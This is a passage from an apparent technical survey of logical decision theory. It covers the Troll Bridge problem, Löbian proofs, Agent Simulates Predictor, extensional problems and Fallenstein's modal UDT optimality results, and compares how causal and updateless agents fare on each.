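PA is consistent, so action 1 should yield 10. But suppose A() returns 1. Then PA has a proof that action 1 leads to 10. PA can prove that this proof exists, so it also proves that A() returns 1 and hence that U() returns 10. Since U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is inconsistent, and U() returns 0.

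PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that action 1 leads to 0. If it also proved that action 1 leads to 10, it would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1, but the agent would take it. PA is sound, so there is no such proof, and the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The post argues that we should trust our intuition that action 1 would not really have led to 0. A causal agent that is at least 50 per cent confident that PA is consistent values action 1 at 5 or more, and at almost 10 if it is nearly certain. It therefore takes action 1 and gets 10.

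A stronger proof system solves both problems as stated. If modal UDT uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, it no longer considers worlds where PA is inconsistent. It takes action 1 and gets the best outcome in Fallenstein's problem and 10 in the other. But if the second problem's payoff is changed to depend on whether PA+1 is consistent, the agent takes the 5 again, because PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either.

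## The Troll Bridge: a case where the causal agent does better

The variant of five-and-ten that pays 10 only if PA is consistent, from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is better known as a story about a bridge. *Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) tells this story and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. Wading through the stream is worth 0 and crossing the bridge is worth 10. But a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as relying on an inconsistent logic. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. As in the earlier variant, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing leads to 10, and otherwise stays off the bridge. Subtracting 5 from each of the earlier payoffs (10, 0 and 5) and doubling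 the result gives the payoffs here (10, −10 and 0), so the decision is the same.

### The proof, line by line

The earlier argument used Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Demski's version uses Löb's theorem, so the argument is easier to adapt to other agents. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, U() returns −10".

1. Suppose PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10. So PA proves this as well.
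4. Crossing can't lead to both −10 and 10, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA can verify that the proof in step 3 exists. From the agent's code, it then proves that the agent crosses.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() returns −10.
8. So if PA proves B, then B is true. PA can follow this argument, so it proves □B → B.
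9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

As before, PA's soundness rules out a proof that crossing leads to 10, so the agent stays and gets 0. A program that simply returns "cross" gets 10.

Demski's version differs from the proof above in two places, both of which commenters questioned. First, he goes directly from the two conflicting utilities to the inconsistency of PA. A commenter supplied step 5. Second, he applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. Another commenter objected that this is invalid in general. If it were allowed, one could assume that PA is consistent (□⊥ → ⊥) and use Löb's theorem to infer a contradiction, so PA would prove its own inconsistency. The order above avoids this problem because step 8 no longer relies on any assumption.

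### Which steps depend on the agent's code

Steps 3 and 5 use the agent's code. The second commenter pointed out that the argument fails if the agent's default is to cross, because crossing then no longer shows that PA proved anything.

Changing the default may not help the agent, though. Suppose an agent stays if PA proves B and otherwise crosses. If PA proves B, this agent stays, which makes B true because its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, and the agent stays because of this spurious proof.

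The ordered search, which checks outcomes from best to worst, never reaches its default, because PA always proves that staying leads to 0. Its choice depends on which action it checks first. If it checks crossing first, it stays. If it checks staying first, it crosses:

1. The first check is whether PA proves that staying leads to 10. Since staying leads to 0, PA can prove this only if it proves that the agent crosses.
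2. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this too, and the agent would stay. So if the agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge is safe. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves that crossing leads to 10.
3. The first check fails, because otherwise PA would have proved that the agent crosses and the agent would have stayed. The second check succeeds, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Demski sketches an argument that the order of the actions makes no difference. But for this agent, his argument shows only that PA proves its own inconsistency, which is weaker than showing that PA is inconsistent.

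This agent still fails if the troll instead blows up the bridge when PA *proves* that PA is inconsistent. PA is sound, so crossing is still safe, but the level-by-level calculation shows that the agent now stays, whichever action its ordered search checks first. Demski defends the problem in a similar way when the default is to cross. He has the troll also blow up the bridge if the agent crosses by default, although he says he has not checked the proof for this version in detail. Either way, he finds it worrying if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default.

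### The causal agent crosses

For a causal agent, the consistency of PA is a node with an arrow into the payoff. Let k be the agent's credence that PA is consistent. Setting the action to "cross" leaves that node alone, so:

- EU(cross) = 10k − 10(1 − k) = 20k − 10
- EU(stay) = 0

The agent crosses if k is above one half. When k is 0.99, crossing has an expected utility of 9.8, and since PA is consistent, the agent gets 10.

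This calculation depends on treating consistency as independent of the action. If the agent used its credence in consistency *given that it crosses*, and PA had proved that crossing implies inconsistency, that credence would be 0 and crossing would be worth −10. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* describes the proof searcher's inference as causally backwards, because it goes from the action to the success of the proof search, and from that success to a property of PA. Cutting the arrows into the action node blocks this inference, but the post argues that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to this operation.

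The independence is also accurate for this agent. It crosses because k is above one half, not because PA has proved something, so its crossing isn't evidence that PA is inconsistent. This could change if the agent got k from PA's theorems, or if the graph had an arrow from the action to consistency.

In Newcomb's problem, CDT also holds a fact fixed while it varies the action. That fact is the prediction, and holding it fixed leads CDT to two-box, even though the prediction would have been different if A() had been a different program. The consistency of PA doesn't depend on which program A() is, so the causal agent loses nothing by holding it fixed.

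CDT's advantage also depends on what the troll punishes. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever an agent crosses and PA proves B, the statement that crossing leads to −10 for that agent. Then □B → B follows from the troll's rule, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B whatever the agent's code is. Every program that crosses gets −10, so a causal agent that knows this doesn't cross. When a commenter suggested defining a "dumb reason" in roughly this way, Demski replied that the definition begs the question of how to evaluate actions.

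### Is staying a mistake?

Demski objects that the proof-based agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He does not fault the agent for staying, since it acts only on proofs and can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent and the bridge would blow up, and therefore it had better not cross.

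Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she should play something else. After some discussion, Demski conceded that a move that looks bad for independent reasons can be reasonable evidence about one's later moves. He still objected to the circular case, where the move looks bad only because of the mistakes one would supposedly make after it. He allowed that the proof-based agent might be closer to the first, reasonable case, since it would never take a risk it could not prove safe.

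Another commenter said that an observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but that the agent, while deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause. Demski agreed. On this view, B is correct as a conditional for predicting the agent, but the agent should not use it as a counterfactual when deciding.

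Defenders of proof-based decision theory can reject that distinction. Demski reports that some of them think it makes perfect sense for the agent to treat PA's consistency as under its control, and therefore consider the problem unfair. He regards this as the crux. In the causalist's favor, PA is consistent and crossing would have yielded 10. But the defenders can reply that the agent as written would never have crossed if PA was consistent, so no run of this program misses out on the 10.

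A commenter called Archimedes doubts that the problem is well-posed and suspects a paradox like Russell's. He argues that if PA is consistent, the agent cannot prove that crossing leads to −10, so Löb's theorem does not apply. But PA proves B whether or not PA is consistent, because step 8 assumes neither that PA proves B nor that the agent crosses. B is a true conditional about an action the agent doesn't take.

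### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that weighs risks should be able to cross without a proof that the bridge is safe. Demski tests this with an evidential agent whose probabilities respect logic, meaning that it gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. The agent has a probabilistic chicken rule:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(stay) = 0, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stay if they tie.

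The troll blows up the bridge if the first rule makes the agent cross. B is again the statement that crossing leads to −10.

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of B, so it can't have crossed because crossing had the higher expected utility. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, so B is true.
4. PA can follow this argument, so it proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

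The agent now values crossing at −10 and stays. It would stay even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain of the explosion. With a loss that small, an agent weighing the risk would cross as long as it put the chance of safety above about one in ten million. Demski considers his agent's refusal an outright mistake, unlike the proof-based agent's.

Demski compares the Troll Bridge to the earlier smoking case, with an inconsistent logic in place of the lesion. The inconsistency would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge, so an evidential agent treats crossing as evidence that the bridge will blow up. Demski concludes that proof-based decision theory is close to EDT, since in both the agent adds the action to what it knows and works out what follows.

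A commenter objected that a real agent might cross before it found the Löbian proof. Demski replied that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. He added that the bounded version of Löb's theorem can make the argument work for limited searches, but only with extra assumptions, because a limited search might miss the proof.

Experience doesn't reliably help either. If the agent is made to cross at random now and then to learn that the bridge is safe, the troll blows up the bridge on those occasions too, because a random crossing isn't made for a good reason, and a similar Löbian proof still works. Demski also considers an agent based on *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements as if they were prices in a betting market. He claims, without giving the proof, that this agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting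 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop.

A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this problem. If it starts out confident that crossing is good, it crosses deliberately, gets 10 and keeps crossing, but if it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only as an experiment and gets punished. Demski does not count this as a true Troll Bridge, because the result depends on the learner's initial beliefs.

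### Proposed solutions

All of Demski's examples rely on some form of chicken rule. Even the simple proof-based agent has one in effect, and so does the ordered search. But removing the rule brings back the spurious proofs from the five-and-ten problem.

Participants at a MIRI workshop conjectured that a short proof that an action leads to some result might identify a genuine counterfactual, even if a much longer proof shows the opposite. According to Demski, Eisenstat designed the Troll Bridge problem to refute this idea. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* limits the agent's search to proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that crossing ends badly grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that crossing leads to 10 must be longer than n, or the agent would find it and cross. The shorter proof therefore gives the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals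 Revisited* proposed a modified conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too.

A commenter suggested that an evidential agent could notice and abandon a dangerous line of thought. Demski objected that this assumes the agent has a reliable way to decide when to stop thinking. Because the Löbian proof is short, the agent would have to stop early, when its beliefs are least reliable.

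*passing troll bridge* modifies a logical inductor by limiting the bets its traders can make. This loosens the agent's link to logic, so a proof that crossing is bad might not convince it, which breaks the step from □B to B. The post calls the construction "horribly hacky" and says the true solution will probably avoid forced exploration. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) finds this kind of solution unprincipled. A tighter link to logic normally improves an agent's beliefs, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

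**Separating counterfactuals from conditionals.** Demski's preferred approach keeps the link to logic but gives the agent a separate set of counterfactual expectations, which need not change when PA proves a conditional. Even if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, the agent can still expect 10 from crossing and therefore cross, so step 2 of the probabilistic proof fails.

Any theory with its own counterfactuals can do this, including CDT. But Demski argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that it would accept individually but that together lose money whatever happens. He therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in situations that actually arise and differ only in hypothetical ones. An agent on the Troll Bridge meets this condition if it expects 10 from crossing, both counterfactually and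 conditionally. It crosses and gets 10, so there is no PA proof of disaster to make the two expectations differ.

Demski lacks a general rule that produces such expectations. One candidate uses a bet on the result of crossing that is refunded if the agent doesn't cross. A proof of "crossing leads to −10" does not automatically change the bet's price. Nobody profits by betting on disaster unless the agent crosses and gets a bad result. Demski leaves open how to define these bets within logical induction, and whether agents that use them would do well on other problems.

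## Problems that depend on how the agent reasons

The troll responds to why an agent crosses the bridge as well as to whether it crosses. How the agent reasons can also matter in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. Such a predictor can't run A(), so it has to reason about the agent's code, and some ways of reaching a decision are easier to follow than others.

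### A predictor that the agent can outthink

Gary Drescher proposed the problem called Agent Simulates Predictor in April 2010, and *Example decision theory problem* brought it to LessWrong in 2011. In this version, P() is the predictor:

```
def U():
    box2 = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else 1000 + box2

def P():
    for each PA+1 proof of at most N symbols:
        if it proves "A() = 1": return 1
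        if it proves "A() = 2": return 2
    return 2

def A():
    read every PA proof of at most M symbols
    return the action with the highest proven utility
```

The agent is Slepnev's from 2010, with M as its limit. M is so much larger than N that the agent can retrace the predictor's entire run. The predictor has one advantage, which is that it reasons in PA+1 and so can rely on PA being consistent. The agent takes both boxes:

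1. P() always halts, so PA can prove what it returns by retracing its run, and M leaves room for that proof. PA therefore proves that box2 has some particular value b.
2. From the text of U(), PA then proves A() = 1 → U() = b and A() = 2 → U() = b + 1,000.
3. Suppose the agent returns 1 anyway. It must have found a proof that action 1 leads to at least b + 1,000. With step 2, this means PA proves A() ≠ 1. But PA can also retrace the agent's run and prove A() = 1, so PA is inconsistent.
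4. PA is consistent, so the agent returns 2.

The argument is the same whether b is 0 or 1,000,000, so the predictor can use it before its own search has finished. PA+1 has a fairly short proof that A() = 2. If N is large enough to include that proof, the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A program containing only "return 1" would get $1,000,000, since the predictor easily proves that it returns 1.

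A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* pointed out that the problem is underspecified without a rule for what the predictor does when it finds no proof. The program above leaves the box empty in that case, so the agent gets $1,000 even if N is too small. If the program filled the box instead, an agent too complicated for the predictor could take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

CDT also takes both boxes, for its usual reason, even if it calculates the prediction first. The predictor needs only a short proof to foresee this, so CDT also gets $1,000. The extra computing power doesn't change CDT's choice, but UDT loses the advantage it had in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

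### Stronger axioms or longer proofs

UDT does not always lose when the agent and the predictor have different abilities. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two cases in which one player searches all PA proofs and the other searches proofs of limited length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound.

| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's payoff |
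|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | limited ZFC proofs | all PA proofs | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | all PA proofs | limited ZFC proofs | $1,000 |

In the first case, ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then it does, because PA is sound. The converse holds because the agent's search is finite, so PA can prove its outcome. The agent therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, and it one-boxes.

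In the second case, the predictor's search is finite, so the agent can work out the contents of the box directly and then treats them as fixed. The predictor is right in both cases, but the agent's proof connects the prediction to the choice only in the first. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two results by replacing the limits on proof length with oracles of different strengths.

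One commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* thought two-boxing might be defensible in the second case, since the agent's system doesn't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing leads to $0 but not that it leads to $1,000,000. An agent that was merely ignorant about the predictor would presumably prove neither.

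### Attempts to repair the agent

Nesov suggested that the agent should decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to follow its reasoning. Slepnev thought this might one day solve the problem but didn't know how to formalize it. In a later discussion, a reader objected that if the predictor expects one-boxing, an exhaustive search will find the proof that retraces the predictor's run, and the agent will then take both boxes. Nesov answered that the agent must act before it reaches proofs of that length.

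To do so, it must stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have verified that the predictor makes no mistakes. One commenter thought the bounded version of Löb's theorem makes it very unlikely that any proof length satisfies both conditions. They expected that an agent based on logical induction, the betting-market method from the discussion of the Troll Bridge, would have stopping points that satisfy both.

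A predictor that simulates the agent for N steps instead of searching for proofs creates a further obstacle. The predictor's code must contain N, which takes about log₂ N bits to write if N is a large random number with no shorter description. Any proof about U() has to quote the code of U(), including N, so it is longer than log₂ N bits, and there are at least N texts of that length. An agent that checks them one by one therefore needs more than N steps, and the simulation ends before the agent decides. An agent with an oracle can avoid the exhaustive search. If it finishes in fewer than N steps, it can use the oracle to confirm that the predictor is correct, and it one-boxes.

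In another proposal, the agent first searches U() for functions that provably return the same value as A(), then replaces all of them with each possible action in turn. If it could prove that P() = A(), it would one-box. Slepnev replied that this resembles his earlier idea of finding a formula that provably gives U() in terms of A() and choosing the action that maximizes its value. Many formulas can meet that condition, and the search might first find "U() is 1,000 whatever A() returns", in which case the agent takes both boxes and makes the formula correct.

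A more ambitious repair extends updatelessness to mathematical facts. Proof-based UDT ignores its observations when it chooses a policy, but it uses every theorem it has found, including theorems about the prediction. A *logically updateless* agent would choose how to respond to the result of a calculation before doing the calculation. Nobody in these discussions had a satisfactory way to build one. The same issue arises when two players bargain over $10 and get nothing if their demands total more than $10. A weak player can demand $9, confident that a stronger opponent will simulate it, take the demand as given and settle for $1.

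### Is the problem fair?

The earlier defence of Newcomb's problem was that the predictor responds only to what the agent decides. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* accepts that defence but doubts that it works for Agent Simulates Predictor, because the predictor can only predict agents with simple enough algorithms. A program that returns 1 immediately gets $1,000,000, while one that returns 1 after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow gets nothing, although both take the same box.

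One reply is to consider a long series of these problems in which both players can see all the earlier rounds. If the predictor learns by logical induction, it will eventually recognize any regular pattern of choices, whatever code produces it, so in the long run the agent's payoff depends only on its policy. This makes the series fair, but not the single round with a fixed limit on proofs.

Another commenter placed the problem between Newcomb's problem and the earlier one in which a predictor pays people for choosing alphabetically. The payoff depends on how the agent reasons, but an agent that wants the money could in principle get it by finding a short argument for one-boxing. To get the alphabetical predictor's money, the agent would have to stop choosing on the basis of payoffs.

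### Extensional problems

An *extensional* problem is one whose outcome depends only on the action taken, not on the program that took it. Fallenstein made this exact using provability logic. Let **a** stand for a list of letters, one for each action, that shows which action an agent takes. A decision problem is then a list of formulas P₁(**a**), …, Pₙ(**a**), exactly one of which is true, and the true one gives the outcome. The problem is *provably extensional* if provability logic proves

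(**a** ↔ **b**) → (P(**a**) ↔ P(**b**))

This means any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The condition holds whenever the letters for the agent's action never occur inside a box. Newcomb's problem meets the condition when the predictor calls A(), and so does the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy.

It can fail when the world responds to what PA proves about the agent. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. A program that always cooperates gets 2 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with it. The ordered search discussed earlier also cooperated with FairBot, but PA could not prove that it would, so FairBot defected and the search got 0.

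A problem can also be extensional without being provably so. Fallenstein's variant of five-and-ten punishes action 1 only if PA proves that the agent avoids it. Every agent that takes action 1 in fact gets the best outcome, but PA cannot prove this. PA cannot rule out the possibility that it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. In that case, a program that always takes action 1 and one that takes it if and only if PA is consistent would both take action 1, but only the first would get the best outcome.

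### Problems built against a given theory

Even extensional problems can be set up so that a chosen theory does badly. The LessWrong user drnickbone described several in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. In one, the predictor has simulated an agent that follows TDT, Yudkowsky's forerunner of UDT, and has filled the opaque box if and only if the simulated agent one-boxed. The same can be done to a proof-based agent. Let T() be that agent's program, and A() the program of whoever is now playing:

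```
def U():
    box2 = 1000000 if T() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else 1000 + box2
```

If A() is the same program as T(), this is Newcomb's problem, and the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Since T() returns 1, the box is full for every agent. A causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The problem is extensional because the payoff depends only on the player's action. Yet T() cannot get the larger amount, because the box would be empty if T() returned 2.

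In another of drnickbone's problems, the player may take one of ten boxes. The predictor works out which box a TDT agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie, and puts $1,000,000 in it. The TDT agent does best by choosing at random, which gives it a 10 per cent chance of getting the money. A deterministic proof searcher does worse if the predictor bases the placement on that agent's choice instead. For each box, PA proves that if the agent takes it, it is empty, so the agent takes the first box on its list. If that is box 1, the money is in box 2, and any other program can get it by taking that box.

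Commenters disagreed about whether such problems are fair. One compared them to a predictor that checks for a theory by name and punishes its followers. Another observed that only the TDT agent has to consider that it might be the simulation, so it doesn't face the same problem as other agents. But drnickbone noted that causalists make the same charge of "rewarding irrationality" against Newcomb's problem.

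In a variant that treats both theories alike, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes. Both agents therefore find the box full half the time. The TDT agent one-boxes and averages $500,000, while the CDT agent two-boxes and averages $501,000 because it always collects the extra $1,000. TDT would not gain by switching to two-boxing, because the box would then always be empty and both agents would get $1,000. The commenter who described this version concluded that an agent making its best available choice will sometimes still do worse than another agent.

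A theory might escape by varying its code slightly, since an agent whose program differs from the simulated one by a single comment might treat the simulation as a different agent and take both boxes. However, agents that distinguish themselves from near copies this way may also stop cooperating with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Also, drnickbone pointed out that for each variant there is still a problem in which the predictor simulates that variant.

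Fallenstein turned this into a general construction. For any modal theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes available:

1. Define a world that compares two actions, **a** and **b**. It returns the best outcome if they differ and the second-best if they match.
2. Use the fixed-point theorem from modal UDT to find the action **b** that T takes when it plays in this world and **b** is its own action.
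3. Keep that **b** as a fixed part of the world, and let **a** be the action of whoever plays.

T matches itself, so it gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best. The player's action never occurs inside a box, so the problem is provably extensional. Since every modal theory has a problem of this kind, no modal theory does best on all extensional problems.

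Modal UDT with two actions shows how this works. Here is the level-by-level calculation for the problem built against it, if it checks action 1 first:

| Level | First successful check | Modal UDT's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 leads to best | 1 |
| 1 | action 2 leads to best | 2 |
| 2 and later | action 1 leads to second-best | 1 |

The real agent takes action 1, so a program that returns 2 gets the best outcome.

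CDT takes a causal graph as input, so it is not a modal theory, but the informal construction also works against it. The predictor finds out which action a CDT agent takes in the problem and gives the best outcome to any agent that takes a different action. For the CDT agent, this is a version of Death in Damascus in which Death's appointment book is always right.

One objection to judging an agent this way is that the construction shows that a different program would have done better, not that T would have done better by acting differently. If T had taken the other action, the world would have compared that action with itself and still returned the second-best outcome. Another objection is that the winner succeeds only by using information that T lacks. In the discussion of Fallenstein's construction, one commenter called a similar example a computational trick. The winner has to compute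 for longer than the loser, and the loser could do equally well if it were given the winner's decision.

### Fallenstein's optimality theorem

The second objection suggests the weaker standard of how well an agent does once it has enough information. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ as an extra axiom). Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had earlier proved a version for agents with bounded proof searches.

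The proof starts from the table of payoffs. In an extensional problem, every agent that takes action i receives the same outcome, f(i). Let φ be the statement that, for each i, a program that simply returns i gets f(i).

1. Every agent takes some action i and gets f(i). The best outcome any agent can get is therefore the best one in the table. Call it o*, and let i* be an action that leads to it.
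2. Suppose modal UDT takes i*. It then acts like the program that simply returns i*. PA can prove that the problem is extensional, so it proves that both get the same outcome, and by φ that outcome is o*. PA+φ therefore proves "if the agent takes i*, it gets o*".
3. PA+φ is sound because φ is true, so the earlier guarantee for the ordered search applies, and the agent gets the best outcome that PA+φ can prove for any action. By step 2 this is no worse than o*, and by step 1 it is no better, so the agent gets o*.

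In the theorem, φ gives the agent the complete table of payoffs, and UDT provably uses it correctly. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that the agent can succeed with less information. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival theory if UDT's proof system can prove which action the rival takes on the problem and what outcome it gets. By extensionality, the system can then prove that UDT would get the same outcome from the same action. UDT's search stops at this proof unless it has already found an outcome at least as good.

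Fallenstein and a colleague then found that the axiom need not mention the problem. PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+3 and beyond are defined in the same way. For every provably extensional problem, there is a number n₀ such that modal UDT does best with PA+n whenever n ≥ n₀. This also holds for the version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

The level-by-level method shows why. The statement φ contains no letters, only boxes, connectives and ⊥, so its truth value stays the same from some level onward. Since φ is true, that value is "true". Each added consistency axiom rules out one more level, starting from 0, so only levels n and above remain for PA+n. Once n is past the last level where φ is false, PA+n proves φ.

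In the simplest version of the Troll Bridge problem, an explosion is possible only at level 0, so PA+1 is enough for modal UDT to cross.

### Why the two results are compatible

The theorem and the impossibility result are compatible. Every provably extensional problem has a version of modal UDT that is strong enough for it, but no single version is strong enough for all such problems, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is the largest.

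In the problem built against modal UDT with PA, the agent actually takes action 1, but PA cannot rule out level 1, where the agent takes action 2. PA+2 rules out levels 0 and 1, so it can prove that action 2 leads to the best outcome, and modal UDT with PA+2 gets that outcome. But a problem can also be built against this stronger agent. PA+4 is enough to solve that problem, and another can be built against the agent with PA+4. An agent that does not yet know which problem it faces cannot use the theorem to determine how large an n it will need.

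The theorem also doesn't cover problems that respond to proofs about the agent. Consider two worlds. An agent wins in the first only if it takes action 1 and PA proves that it does, and wins in the second only if it takes action 2 and PA proves that it does. If PA were inconsistent, every proof search would succeed, so a modal theory would take the same action in both worlds. PA can prove this, so if it also proved that the theory takes action 1 in the first world and action 2 in the second, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible. So no modal theory wins in both worlds, although for each world there is a constant program that wins. The difficulty disappears if the worlds instead require proofs in PA+100. As a commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* noted, an agent can then win by taking one action if its proof search succeeds and the other if it fails.

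For CDT, the theorem implies only that no causal agent gets a better outcome than modal UDT with a strong enough proof system on a provably extensional problem. CDT can do equally well. A causal agent whose graph gives the outcome f(i) for each intervention do(i) also takes the best action, without any proofs about itself. The usual graph of Newcomb's problem doesn't match f, because an intervention on the final choice doesn't change the prediction. If the intervention is instead on the output of the program that the predictor also runs, the graph matches f, and CDT takes one box.

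## What it takes to compare the two agents on the same problem

CDT takes a causal graph and UDT takes programs, and neither can use the other's input. For each problem, someone therefore had to write both and treat them as descriptions of the same situation. The table shows what each agent received and what it did. UDT is the ordered search in every problem except Agent Simulates Predictor, where it is the version with a limit on proof length. Amounts for the blackmail problems are in millions of dollars.

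| Problem | Held fixed in the graph | Contents of U() | CDT | UDT | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-and-ten | nothing that matters | one call to A() | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | none, but other search orders can find a spurious proof and take the 5 |
| Newcomb's problem | the prediction | the predictor's call to A() and the real one | both boxes, $1,000 | one box, $1,000,000 | UDT's supposition covers the predictor's call |
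| Newcomb's problem with a prediction about UDT | the prediction | the predictor's call to T(), a UDT agent | both boxes, $1,001,000 | one box, $1,000,000 | UDT's choice fills the box for every player |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, exact copy | the copy's move | two calls to A() | defects, 1 | cooperates, 2 | UDT's supposition covers the copy |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot | FairBot's move | FairBot's search for proofs about A() | defects, 1 | cooperates, 0 | UDT finds no useful proof |
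| Evidential Blackmail | the scandal | an average over the scandal | refuses, −0.6 | refuses, −0.6 | none |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | the virus's release | the researcher's prediction from A() | pays, −100 | refuses, 0 | CDT chooses after seeing the virus |
| Retro Blackmail | the stolen copy's behaviour | a call to the copy, A2() | pays, −100 | refuses, 0 | UDT's supposition covers the copy, and CDT pays even if it chooses policies |
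| Counterfactual mugging | the coin, after heads | an average over the coin | refuses, $100 on average | pays, $5,050 on average | UDT still counts the tails case |
| Troll Bridge | PA's consistency | a payoff that depends on PA's consistency | crosses, 10 | stays, 0, if it checks crossing first | UDT infers from crossing that PA is inconsistent |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | the prediction | the predictor's search for short proofs about A() | both boxes, $1,000 | both boxes, $1,000 | none |

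Some of these differences come from the agents, and others from whoever prepared the inputs.

### A program does not fix a graph

The three-line program for Newcomb's problem leaves open whether the predictor's call to A() is part of the agent's action. Rewriting the program can hide the question altogether. This version returns the same amount as the original for either action:

```
def U():
    return 1000000 if A() == 1 else 1000
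```

CDT takes one box if its graph is based on this text, because the graph has a single arrow, from A() to the payoff. It takes both boxes if the graph is based on the original text, with a node for each call, because the prediction is then a separate variable. PA proves the same payoffs from either text, so UDT takes one box each time.

A causalist can reply that a causal graph should represent what influences what in the world, not the layout of some code, and that nothing the agent does today can change what the predictor did yesterday. This is a good answer, but it relies on when and where each calculation takes place, which U() does not specify. Anyone who turns a program into a causal graph has to add that information. For example, the same program describes Counterfactual Blackmail and Retro Blackmail, although a causal agent that chooses policies refuses in one and pays in the other.

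### A graph does not fix a program

The usual graph of Newcomb's problem has a hidden predisposition that influences both the prediction and the choice. Suppose half of all players take one box and the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. In Neal's town of Norwegians and Italians, the predictor looks up each player's nationality. A different predictor might run the player's program and reverse the answer one time in five. Either way, 80 per cent of one-boxers and 20 per cent of two-boxers find the opaque box full, and an intervention on the choice leaves it full half the time. The arrows are the same, as is the joint distribution of prediction and choice. CDT takes both boxes in each case, but UDT does not:

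| How the predictor works | Payoff PA proves for one box | Payoff PA proves for both boxes | UDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks up nationality | $500,000 | $501,000 | both boxes |
| runs A(), with errors | $800,000 | $201,000 | one box |

A graph with a marked action also leaves out how the agent arrives at that action. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that might overheat, in a world where some actions take more computation than others. A model that replaces all the agent's transistors with one node may lack the information needed to predict overheating. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a fast program and a slow one can both return 1 and earn different amounts, yet do(1) describes both. The program U() can also omit this information. A plain call to A() gives it the agent's answer but not the running time, so U() can represent overheating only if it simulates the agent's computation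 step by step.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an exact translation between two other input formats. They study AIXI, an idealised learning agent whose hypotheses give the probability of each observation for any sequence of actions, with the actions coming from outside the model. A *joint* hypothesis also assigns probabilities to the actions. Translating an ordinary hypothesis into a joint one requires adding those probabilities, which can be chosen arbitrarily, and translating back discards them.

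When the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true, it matters whether we average over the hypotheses before or after conditioning on the action. Take two equally likely joint hypotheses about Newcomb's problem. In one, the opaque box is full and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.9. In the other, the box is empty and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.1. If we discard the action probabilities from each hypothesis and then average, the box is full with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, as CDT assumes. If we average first and then condition on one-boxing, the probability is 0.9, as in EDT. Wyeth and Hutter's joint version of AIXI averages first, and they describe its beliefs as encoding a kind of evidential decision theory.

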